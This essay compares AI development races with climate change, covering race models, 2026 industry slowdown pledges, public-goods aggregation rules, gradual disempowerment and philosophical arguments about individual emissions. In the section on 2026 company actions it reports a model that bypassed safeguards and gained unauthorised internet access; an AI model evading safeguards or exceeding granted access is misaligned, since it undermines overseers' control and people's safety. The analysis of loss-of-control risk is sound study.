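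More information usually makes disaster more likely. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is, and the chance of disaster for the two bitter rivals rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. At low enmity and low *μ*, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Another exception to the general pattern is that extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

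In the example of the ten countries, by contrast, a country gains 2 by emitting whether or not it likes its neighbours or knows what they are doing. Unlike the countries in this simple example, AI developers may therefore have reasons to reduce hostility, and they may need to be careful about what they disclose. A company that publishes how capable its latest model is may frighten a close rival into cutting corners, while an inspector's report on its safety practices need not have that effect. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability can damage the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

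The model assumes that every team understands the risk and dislikes disaster. Without that assumption, lower enmity would do much less good.

### Do the developers want to slow down?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks many AI developers do not face the same incentives as countries that emit. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he rejected the idea that AI is mainly a coordination problem. He said too many of the people involved do not believe in the risks, or perhaps do not care about them. He expected Anthropic's competitors to be delighted if it dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious staff.

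Karnofsky also imagined everyone who shared his worries leaving AI companies. He expected progress to slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on AI, but thought others would take most of the investment. This is a claim of replaceability, meaning that if one contributor withdraws, another takes its place and the outcome hardly changes. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but he thought such a withdrawal would do more harm than good.

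He accepts the moral rule behind the comparison with climate change. With something like littering, he said, it makes sense to ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like you did the same. But he denied that this helps with AI, because his own decision has little connection with the decisions of people who want to race. He compared the situation to being in a wilderness with tigers that want to kill you, and said that fighting back is not defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

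Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder and its president, and his argument supports the company's strategy, which is a reason to examine it closely. But he also told Wiblin that getting the risk really low would require everyone to follow the same rules. If the other companies are in deadlock, his case for outside regulation is even stronger than in a prisoner's dilemma, because they will not agree to slow down voluntarily. We cannot tell from his argument how many companies really are like the tigers.

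Many employees of those companies gave a different account a year later, in July 2026, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took this as evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. People like Pachocki are at the centre of the race and are not indifferent to the danger. However, their signatures do not commit their employers and are weak evidence about companies whose leaders disagree.

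### What companies and governments did in 2026

In all three games, a developer does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to call for restraint whatever it plans to do itself. Readers therefore cannot tell from its words alone which game it is in. Restraint that involves some sacrifice is better evidence. Support for a law that would bind the developer itself is also better evidence, since a developer in deadlock would normally oppose such a law.

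*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to control the pace of AI development. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter sought the ability to coordinate later, not an immediate slowdown. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the head of Anthropic (Amodei, 2026), went further and called for slower progress. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other steps required cooperation from others.

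*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

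The companies' actions were more mixed. In February Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer might behave this way in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since holding back alone would put it at a disadvantage in both. The change also shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise that becomes inconvenient.

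OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company is willing to hold back alone, since a company may have to stop after an accident simply to repair its systems. The delay was limited, however, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued.

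Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and he presented his company's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the shorter period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he now thought Anthropic was offering to slow to about 85. The difference between the two periods is what one would expect of a company that will accept a longer wait only if its rivals must accept it too.

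Companies have found it hard to fully keep even their promise on evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the access companies have given evaluators but says it falls short of what an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Limited access is a problem in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since companies need to be able to check that their rivals are holding back.

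None of these steps was legally binding. In September the White House and six companies signed an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan says has no penalties and no limit on speed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. Audits may make an AI system safer, but in Gan's model they do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up.

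Governments have some binding rules on AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) mentions European obligations for the most capable models and a Californian duty to report serious incidents. These rules address particular dangers, and a company can comply with them while developing AI as fast as it likes. In the United States, an executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and rejected mandatory licensing.

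Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has asked for binding rules, including a power to hold back frontier development. His proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so his support does not look like an attempt to burden smaller competitors. It suggests that Anthropic is not in deadlock over a slower pace, meaning that it would rather all frontier developers slowed down than none. This may not extend to a complete stop, since Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because AI has great benefits. thezvi wants him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, the obstacle is coordination; otherwise, even a perfect agreement would not bring about a pause.

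The evidence from 2026 therefore partly supports Karnofsky. Some developers would probably slow down somewhat if others did, and a few have made modest sacrifices without waiting for the rest. Other developers see less need to slow down, and the US government has so far declined to require it.

### Does it help that there are so few of them?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group gets a larger share of the benefit from its own contribution, so contributing may be worthwhile even if others do nothing. A small group also takes less effort to organise, and its members can more easily notice who isn't contributing.

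The ten countries can illustrate the first of these reasons. If the total damage from each emission stays at 10 but fewer countries share it, each emitter bears more of the damage it causes. With ten countries, an emitter gains 3 and bears 1 of the damage. With four, it bears 2.5, so it still gains slightly more than it loses. With three, it bears about 3.3, which is more than it gains, so each country holds back without any agreement.

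Olson's argument gives some reason to expect more cooperation on AI than on climate change, since only a few companies are frontier developers. The race models mostly support this, because adding competitors usually increases the danger. Companies in the same country also have a government that can regulate them all, whereas emitting countries have no authority above them, which is part of what Gardiner calls the global storm. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreement.

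The advantage has limits. In the example, only the countries that emit suffer. An AI catastrophe would harm billions of people who do not own or run an AI company, and Gan's common rule leaves out their losses. Three companies could cooperate perfectly and still choose a pace that suited them but was far too dangerous for everyone else.

Small groups can also cooperate for bad ends, such as fixing prices, and competition law exists partly to stop them. Amodei says some ways of coordinating the pace of AI development would be legally difficult without government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he favours limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety. An exemption would have to allow companies to agree on a slower pace but on little else.

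Finally, companies inside and outside the group may not see each other as partners. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and says they have a substantial advantage over China in computing power. A company that believes this may welcome limits on its American rivals while opposing any that would let China catch up. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* raises a similar worry, that a slowdown might only let the least cautious developers catch up.

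One such developer could matter more than one emitting country does in the example. If nine of the ten countries stop emitting, nine-tenths of the damage disappears, but if two of three AI companies slow down, the third might still build the system that causes the catastrophe.

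## Does risk from AI add up the way emissions do?

Individual contributions to AI risk may not combine the way emissions do. This matters for responsibility because people can only have shares of a harm if there is a sensible way to divide it.

### Sums, thresholds and weakest links

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules also matter in practice. If three people contribute *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the amount available to everyone, *X*, could be:

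- **Summation:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃
- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest of the three
- **Best shot:** *X* = the largest of the three

The economist Scott Barrett applies these rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He also describes "binary" goods, such as eradicating a disease, which countries either achieve or don't. Harms can be binary too, if they occur only once contributions reach a threshold.

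Suppose three factories release 5, 3 and 2 tonnes of a chemical into a lake, and each tonne kills ten fish. In this example of summation, the factories together kill 100 fish, and their shares of the harm are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Any factory that releases one tonne less saves ten fish.

Now suppose all the fish die once the chemical reaches 8 tonnes. Closing either the largest or the middle factory would save them, but closing the smallest would still leave 8 tonnes in the lake. If the threshold were 4 tonnes, no factory could save the fish by closing alone. The factories release the same amounts as before, but those amounts no longer show how much difference each factory makes.

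As an example of the weakest-link case, imagine three farms behind a single sea wall. Each farmer maintains one section, and the sections are 5, 4 and 2 metres high. A 3-metre flood comes in over the lowest section and ruins all three farms. Raising the highest section to 6 metres would not help anyone, but raising the lowest to 4 metres would double everyone's protection.

Hirshleifer found that the usual undersupply of public goods tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. The farmer with the lowest section of wall has a strong reason to build because he can't rely on his neighbours' walls. If one good invention would protect everybody, each person may wait for someone else to invent it. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported these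 predictions.

### Why carbon dioxide is close to a sum

Carbon dioxide behaves much like the chemical in the first version of the lake. In the *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment of climate science, Allan, Arias and colleagues report that warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Their best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

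People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, those emissions would cause about 1.08°C of warming, close to the IPCC's estimate that humans had warmed the planet by 1.07°C by the 2010s. The match is partly a coincidence, since other greenhouse gases added warming and air pollution took some away. Because warming is roughly proportional to emissions, a country that emitted a tenth of the carbon dioxide caused about a tenth of the warming from it, or around 0.11°C.

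Barrett treats emission cuts as a summation good because it doesn't matter where they happen. A reviewer of *Why Cooperate?*, his later book on global public goods, notes that the world could limit climate change without help from Monaco or Montenegro. Eradicating a disease is different, because even a tiny country where it survived could reinfect everyone else.

An emitter can cancel most of the effect of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide by removing another tonne from the air. According to Allan and colleagues, removing a tonne lowers the concentration by about as much as emitting one raises it, though the reduction may be up to 10 per cent smaller.

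The simple sum works for temperature but is less reliable for damage. Damage can have thresholds. A town's flood defences may cope with several small rises in sea level and then fail after one more. Some damage also outlasts the warming that caused it. If people removed enough carbon dioxide to bring temperatures down, sea levels would still take centuries or millennia to fall.

Other greenhouse gases complicate the accounts further. Methane traps heat more strongly than carbon dioxide but does not last as long, so there is no fixed rate for converting tonnes of one into tonnes of the other. Governments have to choose a rate, and a country with many cattle will look worse under some rates than others. But governments still start from physical amounts they can measure or estimate.

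### Handing over decisions a little at a time

The AI scenario most like climate change is one in which people slowly lose influence over their own societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that leverage, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

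Suppose an insurer lets AI decide its claims, then choose its investments, then hire its few remaining staff. One insurer doing this makes little difference to society, but if most companies and government departments do the same, voters and workers may no longer be able to change much. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations in this direction, because those that keep people in charge will eventually lose out to those that don't.

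Risk from AI resembles emissions in that many contributors each add a little and no single decision determines the outcome. But the contributions to AI risk also reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would protect other workers. Remedies can also create new problems. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state while the state depends less on them. The thousandth company to hand over its decisions to AI might therefore do much more damage than the first.

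*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a process that combines accumulation with a threshold. It contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes it to collapse. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in officials, so that people ignore official advice during a later cyberattack on banks. A society that still trusted its officials might have survived the same attack. Whoever launched the attack would have triggered the collapse, but might have done little of the earlier damage.

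*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents. The risk is therefore diffuse, but it is not a simple sum of the agents' contributions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that increases the danger, not feedback that limits it. People notice what is happening to them and resist. If enough insurers automated their claims, angry customers might persuade a government to ban the practice, so one more insurer doing it could reduce the total risk. The effect of adopting AI depends partly on how people interpret it, unlike the warming effect of carbon dioxide.

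The objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that limit AI may fall behind countries that do not. Nobody yet knows whether resistance or reinforcement would be stronger. Either way, an insurer's decision to automate has no fixed effect like that of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

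### When one developer is careless

Some AI risks depend mostly on the weakest safeguard, much as flooding depends on the lowest part of a sea wall. Suppose three companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Two refuse to help, but the third explains every step. The attacker will use the third, so better safeguards on the other two would make no difference. Barrett similarly calls defence against bioterrorism a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others.

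The chance that a developer loses control of its own system does not fit the weakest-link rule quite so neatly. Imagine that two careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careless one has a 20 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 21.6 per cent

Halving one careful developer's risk lowers the total only to 21.2 per cent, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 11.8 per cent. Most of the risk therefore comes from the least careful developer, though the others still add a little. If all three developers had a 1 per cent risk, the total would be almost exactly 3 per cent, so small independent risks do add up. The weakest-link comparison works best when one developer is much less careful than the rest.

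Hirshleifer's finding that people contribute more under the weakest-link rule is only partly reassuring about AI. The farmers all want to keep the sea out, but an AI developer may doubt that there is a danger, or think that finishing first is worth the risk. A farmer also gains little from maintaining a 5-metre section if a neighbour refuses to raise his above 2 metres. Likewise, a careful developer that thinks a rival will cause a catastrophe anyway may decide that its own precautions are a waste of money.

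Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to do so too, because nobody would then need to pay for vaccination. In a race to build AI, the last careless developer may instead have a reason to stay careless, since precautions would slow it down.

### When one company's progress changes what others do

Competition makes risk from AI harder to add up because even a perfectly safe new model can push rivals to cut corners. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call race dynamics a "risk amplifier", meaning that they make other risks more likely and more severe.

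Suppose company A speeds up its work and adds 10 units of risk. Companies B and C respond by speeding up too, and each adds 5, for a total of 20. A's contribution is 10 if we count only its own work, but 20 if we count everything that would not have happened otherwise. B and C are also responsible for their own choices. If we assign 20 to A and 5 each to B and C, the contributions add up to 30, more than the total of 20.

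Countries also respond to one another. Barrett describes trade leakage, in which one group of countries cuts its emissions and some of its industry moves elsewhere. A country might cut 10 tonnes and cause others to emit 3 more, so global emissions fall by only 7. But each tonne still has an identifiable emitter, and governments can add up the tonnes without working out who influenced whom. With AI, a company's influence on its rivals could matter more than anything it does itself.

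### What could serve as AI's tonne?

Sharing responsibility for AI risk in proportion to contributions would require a unit for measuring those contributions. The most obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Kembery explains that regulators like compute because it is easy to count and models trained with more of it are usually more capable. The EU's AI Act uses it to help identify models that may need closer attention.

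But the same amount of compute produces more capability every year, whereas the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide does not grow in this way. Kembery cites an estimate that language models become twice as efficient about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a given amount of compute would achieve about 20 times as much after three years, though the uncertainty in the estimate puts the figure anywhere from about 7 to 110. The amount of compute is also a poor guide to what a model is for, since a company could use the same amount to forecast the weather or to find weaknesses in computer networks.

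Measuring capability directly would avoid the problem of efficiency, but capabilities don't add up. Two models that can each pass a medical exam do not make one twice as good at medicine. Danger also depends on safeguards and access. A very capable model in a secure laboratory may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

Deployment, meaning how widely and for what purposes people use AI, comes closer to what matters for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. But they admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well those systems serve people. A simple count of decisions would also give choosing an advertisement the same weight as sentencing a prisoner. And measuring deployment would leave out any harm a model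 did while its developer was still testing it.

Revenue is the easiest measure to add up, but it mainly reflects what customers will pay. A company could earn a great deal from a low-risk system for checking invoices, while volunteers could give away a dangerous model. Revenue may help show who can afford safety work, but that is a different question from who causes the risk.

There is no agreed way to measure risk directly, without these substitutes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. A tenth of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more. Carbon dioxide is easier to measure because people can count tonnes without first agreeing on how harmful the warming will be.

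### Work that makes AI safer

Some AI work reduces risk, such as finding a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, or building a tool that repairs software before criminals can attack it. If AI risk had a unit, this work would count as negative risk, as removing carbon dioxide counts as negative emissions.

It can be hard to tell whether a contribution raises or lowers the risk from AI. A method that makes models more reliable may prevent accidents, but it may also make them more profitable and so speed up the race. The repair tool might help criminals find unfixed weaknesses. With carbon dioxide, emitting a tonne clearly warms the planet and removing one cools it.

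Good work in one area may also fail to cancel carelessness in another. A company's excellent safety research is valuable, but publishing it won't prevent harm from a dangerous model that the company then releases. Similarly, a farmer can't make up for a gap in his section of the sea wall by building the rest of that section higher.

Barrett's account of polio vaccines shows how safety research might still help everyone. Scientists in the United States developed two vaccines that people used around the world, which makes the knowledge a best-shot good. But eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because every country has to stop the disease. Similarly, one laboratory might discover how to make AI much safer, but even the least careful developer would have to use the discovery.

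### When can responsibility be shared out?

Because emissions add up, it makes sense to say that a country responsible for a fifth of them should bear a fifth of the cost. People may think it should pay more because it is rich, or less because it did not know emissions were harmful, but a fifth is a starting point. Climate ethicists also dispute whether responsibility can be divided this way for one person's emissions, which are too small to have a noticeable effect.

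Dividing responsibility into shares makes some sense for gradual disempowerment too, since many organisations contribute to it. But nobody can work out how much human influence an insurer removes when it automates its claims department. The insurer may still have a duty to keep people in charge of important decisions, and that duty does not depend on knowing its exact share.

Shares are much less useful under the weakest-link rule. If the sea comes in over the lowest section of the wall, the farmer with that section is answerable for the damage, unless he had a good excuse, such as being unable to afford the repairs. It would be absurd to hold the farmer with the 5-metre section responsible for a third of the damage because he was one of three, and dividing the damage according to the height of each section wouldn't help either.

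The other farmers may still have a forward-looking responsibility to help him. Some poor countries could not eliminate smallpox on their own, and about $98 million in international assistance helped them do it. Eradication then saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. A careful AI developer might likewise reduce risk more by sharing its safeguards with a weaker rival than by slightly improving its own. If the rival doesn't want to be careful, a government may have to impose a minimum standard, though it is an open question whether that standard should be the same for everyone.

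Careful developers can also share the blame if they hurried the careless one or gave it the methods it misused. One could divide responsibility in proportion to the risk each developer took. In the example with chances of 1, 1 and 20 per cent, the careless developer would bear about 91 per cent of the responsibility. But this requires estimates of risk that people can agree on, and it leaves out the pressure the developers put on one another.

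*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health, and argues that AI safety needs broad cooperation that does not make leading developers and states less accountable. Treating every AI risk as a sum of many parties' contributions could weaken that accountability. A company whose negligence caused a catastrophe could claim that its own share was small compared with that of its rivals, investors and millions of customers.

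## Is it wrong to emit if one person's emissions make no noticeable difference?

Warming is roughly proportional to emissions, so one motorist's driving causes well under a billionth of it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a tiny share can make driving wrong.

### The Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asked whether it is wrong to drive a petrol-hungry car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. Many people feel that it is. He examined the moral principles that might justify this feeling and concluded that none shows that individuals are obliged to reduce their emissions.

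Sinnott-Armstrong still accepts that staying at home may be morally better than going for a drive, and that people may be justified in condemning wasteful driving in general. He also thinks individuals ought to press their governments to act on climate change. In his view, it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and leave the law as it is.

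The most obvious principle to apply is that we should not harm others. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that one person's drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change. The climate will change even if the driver stays at home, and her drive would do nothing if nobody else emitted. The Blog of the APA's *climate change and individual responsibility* (2016) gives the example of a flood that injures somebody 35 years from now. By the necessity test, one emitter is causally responsible for the injury only if the flood would not have happened without her emissions, and we can't say that it wouldn't have.

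Sinnott-Armstrong admits that some acts cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose it takes three people to push a car over a cliff with someone inside, and five people are already pushing. A sixth person who joins in helps to kill the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks we call the sixth person's push a cause because that person intends the harm and the act is unusual. The Sunday driver does not intend to warm the planet, and driving is not unusual.

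*Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, a College of Charleston teacher's notes on the article, questions both conditions. If the sixth person pushes the car only for the exercise, but knows that someone is inside, he still shares responsibility for the death. Slave-owning was once common, but slave owners still caused harm. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that owning a slave is enough by itself to harm someone, so it does not have to be unusual to count as causing harm. That answer does not cover the man who pushes for exercise. The Sunday driver resembles him because she also knows what she is contributing to.

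Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the claim that the driver makes climate change worse without exactly causing it. He compares her to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding. The river has more water in it, but nobody downstream is worse off. He thinks climate change gets worse only if more people or animals suffer, and that one drive has no such effect.

Sinnott-Armstrong rejects other principles that do not mention harm directly. One is that people should not do what ought to be illegal. He thinks the government should raise petrol taxes, but he does not think the driver has to post a cheque for the extra tax before the law changes. Another is that people should not do what would be disastrous if everyone did it. It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but a couple may still decide not to have any. He also denies that the drive shows a bad character, because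 he sees no vice in having fun if it hurts nobody.

That last reply, like several of the others, depends on the claim that the drive does no harm. If the claim is false, much of his case fails.

### The expected harm of a drive

An act that will probably do no harm may still be wrong because of the harm it risks. An act's expected harm is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by the probability that the act causes it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan used this idea in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) to explain why people should not buy chicken from factory farms. In a simplified version of his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so only one customer in 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know whether she is that one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to die, so the expected result of buying one chicken is one death.

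The reasoning applies to any number of people. Let *H*(*k*) be the harm if *k* people drive. The harm that *n* drivers do together is the sum of the steps from nobody driving to all of them driving:

*H*(*n*) − *H*(0) = [*H*(1) − *H*(0)] + [*H*(2) − *H*(1)] + … + [*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1)]

If the drivers together do harm, the total is greater than zero, so at least one step on the right must be too. A driver who doesn't know which step is hers can reasonably expect it to be average, so her expected harm is the total divided by *n*.

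In 2011, John Nolt estimated that the average American produces about one two-billionth of current and near-term emissions. If those emissions cause serious suffering or death for four billion people over the next thousand years, the average American's share of that harm is two people. In the same year, Avram Hiller estimated that going for a Sunday drive does about as much expected harm as ruining somebody's afternoon. John Broome, in *Climate Matters* (2012), estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy life, spread over many people.

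These were rough estimates, and economists have since used models to calculate the effect of an extra tonne. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many more people would die from heat, after subtracting those whom warming would save from cold. He found that each extra tonne emitted in 2020 would cause 0.000226 deaths by 2100, or about one death for every 4,434 tonnes. A typical American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, according to the EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*. The expected harm from a year's driving is therefore:

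4.6 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 0.00104 deaths, or about one death for every 960 drivers

In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) has since used a newer model that follows the effects of a tonne until 2300. His main estimate, one death for every 7,309 tonnes, assumes that people will become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer. If they do not, the estimate is one death for every 2,542 tonnes.

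| Year of estimate | Main assumption | Tonnes per death | Drivers per death, for a year's driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The world warms by 4.1°C by 2100 | 4,434 | 960 |
| 2021 | The world warms by 2.4°C by 2100 | 9,318 | 2,000 |
| 2025 | People become less vulnerable to heat | 7,309 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | People stay as vulnerable as they are now | 2,542 | 550 |

A single Sunday drive that emits 20 kilograms causes an expected harm of about 1/370,000 to 1/220,000 of a death, using the main estimates from 2021 and 2025. Bressler counts deaths, not years of life lost. If we assume that each death shortens a life by ten years, the drive takes an expected 14 to 24 minutes from other people's lives.

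The estimates are uncertain. At the low end of the 2021 range, an extra tonne would save lives, because fewer people would die of cold. At the high end, it would cause three times as many deaths as the main estimate. Bressler also leaves out deaths from storms, floods and crop failures, so the full toll could be higher than his main figures.

On the two estimates from 2021, the driver's emissions do more harm when other people emit more. Bressler finds that deaths rise faster and faster as the world warms, so an extra tonne does about twice as much harm if warming reaches 4.1°C as it does if warming stops at 2.4°C. This counts against the common excuse that one's own emissions hardly matter when everyone else is emitting so much.

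### Can we trust averages for such small amounts?

In *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to 3,084 companies. They modelled what would happen if each company kept its promise to cut emissions while nobody else changed course. More than 92 per cent of the companies would save at least one life by 2100. Yet a company that emitted between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year would lower global temperatures by only about a hundred-millionth of a degree.

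Nobody could observe the effect of such a small change. Baldassare and colleagues get their answer from an equation in which deaths vary smoothly with temperature, so even the slightest cooling saves a fraction of a life. A critic who doubts that tiny changes matter will say that the equation already assumes they do.

Mark Budolfson accepts that total harm is the sum of its steps, but doubts that a person should expect to cause an average amount, because businesses have slack. Kagan's butcher might throw away several unsold chickens every week and change his order only if sales moved well outside their usual range. A customer who knew this would have much less than a 1 in 25 chance of affecting the order, because sales are usually far from the point where he would change it.

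This is a good objection to using simple averages for things people buy. If one passenger cancels, for instance, the airline may still fly the plane with an empty seat. The objection is weaker against the example of the Sunday drive, because burning the petrol in the tank releases carbon dioxide whatever the oil company decides. If the driver buys less petrol, other motorists may burn some of what she leaves, but even if they burned half of it, her restraint would still prevent half the emissions. Budolfson is right that the next tonne need not do average harm, though Bressler's results suggest that it may do more.

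Julia Nefsky has questioned whether the total always breaks down into steps that each make things better or worse. In one example, a dial slowly increases an electric shock through a thousand settings. The first is painless and the last is agony, but the victim can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings. Kagan replies that if we kept asking the victim how much pain he felt, his answer would have to change at some point. Nefsky objects that he might change his answer merely because "painful" is a vague word, even though the new setting felt the same as the one before it. This is less of a problem for counting deaths than for measuring pain, because whether someone has died by a certain date is much less vague.

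Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong returned to the Sunday drive in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018). They argue that dangerous climate change emerges from enormous quantities of greenhouse gas, and that the harm done by the whole doesn't show that each small part does harm. They also argue that no one has shown that a single drive has bad expected effects.

Broome replied in *Against Denialism* (2019), where he calls people who hold this view "individual denialists". As Hormio summarises his argument, emissions accumulate and stay in the air for a very long time, and the weather is so sensitive that even a tiny disturbance eventually changes it everywhere. A Sunday drive will therefore cause some storms and prevent others. We can't know whether a particular drive will kill more people than it saves, but we do know that more greenhouse gas makes harmful weather more likely overall,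 so the drive does harm in expectation.

If someone weights a die very slightly towards six, nobody can attribute any particular six to the weighting, which may even have prevented a six on some throws. But anyone who will lose money on sixes has good reason to object. Similarly, our inability to trace a flood to a single car trip doesn't show that the trip was harmless.

I find nothing in the emergence argument that answers this point.

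 Broome's reply does leave open how much expected harm it takes to make an act wrong.

Nefsky has turned this into a dilemma. If 14 to 24 minutes of other people's lives is too little to matter, the expected-harm argument does not show that the Sunday drive is wrong. If it is enough to matter, the argument may also imply that a great deal else is wrong. A short drive to visit a friend might emit 400 grams and take 17 to 28 seconds from other people's lives. Few of us think such a trip is wrong, even though few of us think we may shorten a stranger's life by even that much for our own convenience.

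One answer is to judge how people live overall rather than each trip. Nefsky favours a duty of this kind, which would require people to do enough but leave them some choice about how. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, limits the direct duty to relatively wealthy people and their luxury emissions. They should avoid adding to the risk of serious harm when they can do so without significant sacrifice. This makes it hard to condemn an occasional Sunday drive, but not a weekly habit.

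Broome thinks people can also meet their duty by offsetting, which means paying for someone else to emit less or to remove carbon dioxide from the air. If the payment works, the driver does no expected harm. Hormio considers offsetting unreliable. For example, paying to protect a forest achieves nothing if nobody was going to cut it down.

### If someone else would burn the petrol

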